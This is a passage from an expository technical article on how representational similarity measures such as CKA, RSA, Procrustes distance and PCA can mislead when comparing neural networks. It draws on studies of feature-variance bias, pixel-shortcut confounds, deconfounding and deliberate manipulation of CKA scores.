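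### Easy features take up more variance

Ordinary training can produce another mismatch. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and the researchers examined the layer just before the output, where both features have the same role.

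They measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025).

CKA weights each direction by the product of its variances in the two networks, so if the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one in both networks, it counts 100 times as much. If a layer with this imbalance had only these two directions, its CKA would be 0.995 with a network that represents only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature. *Representation biases* reports a similar pattern for RSA. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to those trained on the easy one and very different from those trained on the hard one.

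Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance partly to the order of learning. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, even though the networks learned both perfectly.

The other main cause is that a hard feature can be computed in several ways. Take the exclusive-or of two digits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Networks F and G below both compute it, while H reports only the first digit:

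| Digits | F: "either", "both" | G: "only first", "only second" | H: first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

F's readout subtracts its second unit from its first, and G's adds its two units. Both always give the right answer. F puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) at the same point, while G puts (0, 0) and (1, 1) at the same point. The Pearson correlation between the distances in F and G is −0.79, and the correlation of each with H is −0.16. By this measure, F and G are less similar to each other than either is to H, even though F and G compute the same function and H computes an easier one.

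Lampinen and colleagues compared trained networks that had learned different pairs of features, with five random seeds per pair, using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation. They found that two networks that had both learned two hard features could be less similar to each other than each was to one that had learned only easy features. Cosine distance gave similar results.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found a related effect in image classifiers. The images showed objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and each network learned to report one of the three. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average RSA correlation of 0.624. Pairs trained on texture, which is harder, averaged 0.408, lower than the 0.619 between untrained networks. Low similarity between trained networks therefore does not mean that they learned different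 tasks.

The preference for easy features is common but not universal. Residual image networks gave more variance to shape than to colour when classifying single objects, although they learned colour first. In multilayer perceptrons, some combinations of optimiser and dropout reversed the preference by the end of training. Measuring the variance of each known feature is therefore safer than assuming the easiest one dominates.

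### PCA drops the weak feature first

PCA tends to leave out a feature with little variance, however important it is to the output. In one of the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues kept only the leading components of the layer before the output and passed the result to the network's own readout. With two components, accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

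A two-dimensional PCA map of such a layer shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. The hard feature appeared on the third component when the task had one easy feature, on the fourth when it had two, and on the fifth or sixth when it had three or four. With one easy feature, t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly than PCA did, but the hard feature became difficult to see there too as the researchers added easy features.

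The hard feature, though missing from the map, still controls part of the output. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature for every input by shifting the activations along that feature's direction, without changing any answer about the easy feature. This took a smaller shift than reversing the easy feature did, because the hard feature's two values lie closer together. Colouring the map by each of the network's outputs, and checking components beyond the second, would reveal some of what the two-dimensional map omits.

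Giving every direction equal variance is not a good general solution. *Representation biases* points out that all but two directions in this layer are irrelevant to the output, so equalising variance would mostly amplify noise.

### What a limited readout can extract

Distances do matter to function when a later layer's weights cannot be arbitrarily large, as the comparison of A and C showed. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) turn this into an exact result in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*.

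Let z be a list of target values, one per input, and let B be a layer's centred Gram matrix. Suppose a linear readout tries to match z but pays a penalty proportional to the sum of its squared weights. In Harvey and colleagues' version of this problem, the best readout outputs a multiple of Bz. For two networks with Gram matrices B₁ and B₂, the agreement between their outputs is

(B₁z)·(B₂z) = zᵀB₁B₂z.

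If the target values are random, uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average of this expression is the sum of the products of matching entries in B₁ and B₂. Dividing that sum by the product of the two matrices' Frobenius norms gives linear CKA. Penalising the size of the output instead of the size of the weights gives the average squared canonical correlation.

If two networks are close by Procrustes distance, their readouts must agree closely on average. But networks whose readouts agree closely on average can still be far apart by Procrustes distance if the difference between their Gram matrices is spread over many directions. Suppose each Gram matrix is scaled to have a total variance of 1, and the networks are as far apart as Procrustes distance allows. The average squared difference between their readouts is 2 if the Gram matrices differ along two equally strong directions, but only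 0.08 if they differ along 50.

The result explains the distances in the circle example. With φ = 0°, a linear readout can separate the horizontal inputs (right and left) from the vertical ones (up and down). With φ = 45° it can't, because the midpoint between the responses to right and left is also the midpoint between the responses to up and down. The CKA of 0.82 therefore reflects a difference in what a linear readout can extract. But the network's task is to reproduce the input, which requires only the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and both networks provide these equally well.

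The main limitation of the reply is that CKA averages over all possible targets, most of which are arbitrary labellings of the inputs that no later layer needs. F and G match perfectly on exclusive-or but differ on other functions of the two digits, and the average combines these results. Two networks can therefore be far apart solely because they differ on targets that are irrelevant to both.

The penalty on weights may also be stricter than the one that applies to a real network. For a feature with a tenth of the variance, the penalised readout gives a tenth of the output. A network can compensate with readout weights about 3.2 (√10) times as large, and the networks in the experiment learned to report the hard feature perfectly. Noise in the activations would limit this compensation, as it would for A and C.

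Later layers are usually nonlinear as well, and can extract more than a linear readout can. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that similarity depends on which readouts are allowed, so two representations that differ when only rotations are allowed may be equivalent under a more flexible transformation. It concludes that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Functional similarity here means similarity in what another network could extract from a layer, so this does not contradict Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with the same hidden layer can compute different functions.

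Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing z in advance instead of averaging over all targets. With exclusive-or as the target, F and G would then agree completely. Scaling the two outputs to the same length before comparing them would also prevent a feature from counting less because it has little variance. However, the researcher has to know which features to test, and a feature that nobody thought of may be one that has little variance and is hard to find.

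## Networks that lie close together but use different features

A short distance between two networks can also be misleading, because the networks may use different features. Suppose network S has one unit that outputs 1 for anything shaped like an animal, and network T has one unit that outputs 1 for anything covered in fur. Both units output 1 for the cat and the dog and 0 for the car and the truck. The two distance matrices are therefore identical, and the networks match perfectly under RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance, even though one responds only to shape and the other only to fur.

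If we add a hairless cat and a car covered in fake fur, S gives the cat 1 and the car 0, while T gives the cat 0 and the car 1. The Pearson correlation between the two networks' distances then falls from 1 to −0.11, and CKA falls from 1 to 0.11, although neither network has changed.

### A single pixel

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call a high score between systems that use different features a mimic effect. When the score depends on which inputs the researcher chose, they call it a modulation effect. Two systems can score high if pairs of inputs far apart on one feature are also far apart on the other, even if the features don't agree input by input the way shape and fur do for the first four inputs. For example, balloons and light bulbs are alike in both gloss and shape, and dogs differ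 from them in both, so a system that measures only gloss could match one that measures only shape.

Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depends only on the distance between them, and in the other only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Two clusters centred at (1, 8) and (8, 1) are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so points in different clusters are dissimilar in both systems, and the two similarity matrices correlate strongly. Clusters centred at (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also 9.9 units apart but in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation is low.

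They then tried this with VGG-16, an image classifier, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They measured the distances between classes in the last convolutional layer of a normally trained network. They searched for ten pixel positions, one per class, so that the distances between positions had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with the distances between classes. If cats and dogs were close together in that layer, their pixel positions would be too. They added a single pixel to every training image at the position for its class and trained a second network on these images. This network classified images with the pixel perfectly but was near chance without it, so it had learned to rely on the pixel.

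On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. Networks trained with pixel positions that were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the class distances scored much lower, so having the same ten classes does not explain the match. The choice of test images probably raised the score, though. The researchers used only the five images per class that were closest to the class's average response, which gives more weight to the arrangement of the classes than to differences within them.

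The same method worked with brain recordings. Dujmović and colleagues took 3,200 images in eight categories and placed a small white patch in them according to the distances between neural responses in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Networks that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' distance matrix as well as normally trained networks did.

In all these experiments the researchers copied the target's distances into the images, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment is more worrying because it didn't use the target. They placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, for instance with living things near the bottom of the picture and inanimate objects near the top. Networks trained with these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as normally trained networks did, while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored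 significantly lower. Any feature that roughly follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could therefore produce a match. Dujmović and colleagues add that this doesn't show that such a confound explains any published result.

### Inputs that separate the features

These experiments support the idea that better inputs can break the confound. When the researchers removed the pixels from the CIFAR-10 test images, all the pixel-trained networks had low RSA scores with the normal network. The researchers recommend comparing systems on more varied data sets and running controlled experiments that vary one feature independently of the others. Another option is to use "controversial stimuli", inputs for which two models make opposing predictions, such as the hairless cat and the furry car for S and T.

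A test in *ReSi* shows that separating the features does not always reveal that networks use different ones. The researchers trained groups of networks on data with an added shortcut feature, which gave away the correct label for a different share of the examples in each group. They then compared the networks on test inputs with random shortcuts, which were unrelated to the real content. A good measure should find networks from the same group more similar than networks from different groups. For ResNet-18 on photographs, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance all separated the groups perfectly. For the language model BERT on film reviews, the best of the 24 measures scored only 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

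Testing for shared features also requires knowing which features to separate. Natural photographs contain a huge number of features that vary together, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes all such confounds. A good match on one set of photographs is therefore weak evidence of shared features. The evidence is much stronger if the match holds across several sets, each designed to rule out a specific alternative.

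If the meaning of a state lies in its position relative to other states, as Churchland suggested, then S and T arguably do represent the first four inputs in the same way, but this conclusion holds only for those four inputs.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Even random weights preserve much of the similarity among the inputs, as the maps of handwritten digits showed, so this similarity appears in both networks' distance matrices and raises the score between them. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two "random" networks by adding large, independent noise to every weight of a pretrained network. The CKA between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After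 a correction for input similarity, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

The correction uses regression. For CKA, the steps are:

1. Compute the Gram matrix K⁰ of the inputs themselves, such as the raw pixels, and the Gram matrix K of each layer.
2. For each layer, find the multiple of K⁰ that comes closest to K. The multiplier is α = ΣKᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σ(K⁰ᵢⱼ)², with both sums running over all entries.
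3. Subtract αK⁰ from K.
4. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has, so set these to zero.
5. Compute CKA between the two remainders.

For RSA, the same subtraction applies to the distance matrices. Step 4 is unnecessary because a rank correlation works on any two lists of numbers.

Suppose the inputs differ only in brightness, with a variance of 10, and two networks preserve this contrast. Each network also adds one contrast of its own with a variance of 1, and the two added contrasts are uncorrelated. CKA is then 100/101, or about 0.99. In both networks α is 1, and subtracting K⁰ leaves only the added contrasts, so the corrected CKA is 0.

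Ordinary CKA measures whether two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, while the corrected version measures whether they have changed the original arrangement in the same way. After the correction, two layers that copied the pixels exactly would have nothing left to compare, even though they are alike. Cui and colleagues accept that in some neuroscience applications researchers want the measure to include input similarity.

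The main test used 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, each compared with one trained on ImageNet. The networks in each pair should have similar early layers because both datasets contain natural photographs. In the third and fourth of eight blocks, corrected CKA rated all 50 pairs as significantly more similar than pairs of random networks, while ordinary CKA rated none of them so. Neither version detected any pairs from the fifth block on. Averaged over all blocks, the correction raised the detection rate from 24% to 50%.

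But the benefit depends on how the random networks are made. An earlier version of the paper also used random networks made by shuffling the trained weights, which keeps the weights' overall distribution. Against these networks, the rate rose only from 41% to 51%.

The correction helped more when the comparisons used different data sets. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the language model XLM-RoBERTa separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each version with the original on text in its own language. The original was trained on more English than any other language, so versions tuned on languages less like English should have moved further from it. Ordinary CKA had a rank correlation of −0.23 with the languages' similarity to English, and corrected CKA had one of 0.72. Four languages are very few for a rank correlation, but the change from negative to positive is large.

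Maps of networks normally use the same inputs for every network, and in that case Cui and colleagues expect both versions to lead to similar conclusions. In one of their tests, which used similarity to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the average correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145. For most maps, untrained reference networks are a simpler safeguard.

### Moving a score without changing the function

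Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, also found high CKA between the early layers of three networks whose features differed. One network had learned the correct CIFAR-10 labels, another had memorised random labels, and the third was untrained. Their filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on their activations showed that the features were not equally useful.

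They also proved how far CKA can fall when some of the inputs move. Take a layer's representation and a copy of it, split the inputs of the copy into two groups, and push the groups further and further apart without changing anything inside either group. The CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖x̄‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) × √γ.

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, x̄ is that group's average response in the original, and all responses are measured from the overall average. The effective dimension γ is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The formula arises because, at a great distance, the copy's Gram matrix depends almost entirely on which group each input belongs to.

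In network A from the four-input example, moving only the truck gives a limit of 0.37. With 10,000 inputs and γ = 100, moving one typical input far enough gives about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 do not move.

To test this on a real network, Davari and colleagues moved responses in the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier in a direction that did not cross class boundaries. CKA fell quickly to near 0, while one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered responses with over 90% accuracy. Moving the response to a single image had the same effect, but only when it was moved a long way.

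They then changed whole tables of CKA values between layers by retraining the network to keep its original outputs while matching a chosen table. The network's original accuracy was 85.9%.

| Target for the CKA table | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |
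| Pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot | 85.3–85.7% |

Like the elephants of Braun and colleagues, these pictures don't arise in ordinary training, but they appear in the table of similarities between layers, which is what a map of layers would display. The block structure could also be removed from a ResNet-34 with five times the usual width, making its table nearly identical to that of a narrow network. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.2%.

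In the network whose layers had all been made similar, PCA of the last hidden layer revealed the manipulation, because part of one class had moved far away from everything else. The retraining produced this shift, which exploits the weakness that the formula describes, without being designed to. Checking for inputs with unusually large responses would therefore have raised suspicion, but the photographs behind the block structure show that such inputs can also arise in normal training. Davari and colleagues advise using other measures alongside CKA, especially for downloaded models whose training is unknown.

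### Changes that CKA misses

A similarity measure can also stay high while a layer loses information that matters. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the weakest. After each removal, they compared the layer with the original and trained a linear classifier on it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different seeds. The classifier's accuracy was initially 80%, and chance was 50%.

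| Measure | Components removed before the change is detectable | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

(Projection-weighted CCA averages the canonical correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity.)

CKA changes slowly because high-variance directions outweigh low-variance ones, as the easy feature outweighed the hard one. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and 99 directions with a variance of 1 each. Removing the 99 weak directions discards half of the variance, but the CKA with the original layer is still 0.995. The Procrustes cosine, which depends on standard deviations instead of variances, falls to 0.71.

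Projection-weighted CCA detects the loss earliest, but it is too sensitive to differences in random seed. For two BERT models that differed only in their seeds, it gave a larger distance between their seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA could distinguish the matching layer from layers 4 and 10, and Procrustes distance could distinguish it from layers at least four or five steps away.

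Sensitivity to the random seed can be useful, however. Ding and colleagues examined 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The copies did about equally well on familiar sentence pairs, but their accuracy on an unusual test set ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The rank correlation between differences in representation and differences in that accuracy was 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. The representations came from familiar sentences, so some of the distance between copies reflected differences in how they would behave on unfamiliar ones.

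When both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds varied, the highest correlation for any measure was 0.24 on a test with antonyms and 0.12 on one with numbers. *From Layers to Networks* later raised these to 0.41 and 0.20 by combining layers before applying CKA. (The paper's column labels for the two kinds of rank correlation appear to be swapped. The values given here are the ones that match Ding and colleagues' Spearman correlations.) Even a correlation of 0.41 is too low to predict from a map how a particular pair of models will differ on such a test.

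### Twenty-four measures and six tests

*ReSi*, published in 2025, extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). It compares last hidden layers, except in the test of layer order. Two of the six tests check whether a measure tracks differences in what the networks predict. The other four use networks or layers whose relations the researchers have good reason to know in advance:

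- Accuracy: do networks with a larger difference in accuracy have less similar representations?
- Outputs: do networks that give more different probabilities for individual inputs have less similar representations?
- Random labels: can the measure separate networks trained with different shares of random labels?
- Shortcuts: can it separate networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees?
- Augmentation: can it separate networks trained on data with different amounts of artificial variation?
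- Layer order: does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

The table gives results for four measures, first for BERT on film reviews and then for ResNet-18 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Jaccard similarity lists an input's nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number in both lists by the number in either. A score of 1 is perfect in every row.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
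|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.23, 0.06 | −0.14, 0.21 | 0.17, −0.11 |
| Outputs | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.54, 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.39, 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.55 |

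No measure was best for every kind of data. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images, although researchers rarely use it for them. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half. The version of RSA tested did not stand out.

The accuracy row is the least informative. It compares ten networks that differ only in their seeds, so there may be little difference in accuracy to detect, and the 45 pairs are not independent. The tests based on known groups are more convincing for images, where several measures separate the groups perfectly. But these tests assume that networks in the same group learn similar representations, which nobody can fully control. Two networks trained with the same share of random labels might solve the task in different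 ways, and a measure that detected this difference would score lower.

Small choices in preparing the data also matter. *ReSi* includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both activation matrices to the same overall magnitude. In the test with random labels, the distance scored 0.49 for BERT with scaling and 0.86 without it. The magnitude evidently carried information about the training, which scaling removed.

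A map of networks needs a distance measure that detects the difference the map is supposed to show. For example, someone who wants to know whether networks rely on shortcuts can train a few that do and a few that don't, and check that the measure separates them on the chosen inputs.

### Do large models really converge?

Feature confounds also matter for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that different models become more alike as they grow because they approach a shared representation of reality. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the similarity scores against chance and found that the trend remained strong only in scores that compare which inputs are neighbours.

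Calibration can't show whether two models agree because they use the same features. The shuffling that estimates chance similarity removes every link between the models, including any due to a feature confound. Suppose we test S and T on images of 100 furry animals and 100 smooth vehicles. Their raw similarity is 1, nearly all shuffled scores are far lower, and the calibrated score is still 1. A high calibrated score rules out coincidence and the effects of width and depth, but the models may still use different features of the same scenes.

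An image model might group beach photographs by their colours while a language model groups the captions by the word "sea". Agreement between the models might then rise with size only because larger models are better at picking up such cues. Supporters of the hypothesis could answer that colour and wording go together because both come from the same beach, and that this is what convergence means. The two explanations make different predictions for inputs that break the link, such as a beach at night or a blue wall. If larger models still agreed more about the neighbours of such inputs, the case for a shared representation would be much stronger.

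The choice of inputs may especially affect agreement about neighbours. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared models on subsets of ImageNet of different sizes. Linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while a version of CKA with a narrow kernel, which depends mainly on close pairs, needed 30,000. The paper concludes that local measures are more sensitive to the particular images used. Gröger and colleagues' neighbour score is a different local measure, and they used only 1,024 images. Repeating their comparison on several independent and more varied sets of images would show whether the surviving trend comes from the models alone or partly from those 1,024 images.
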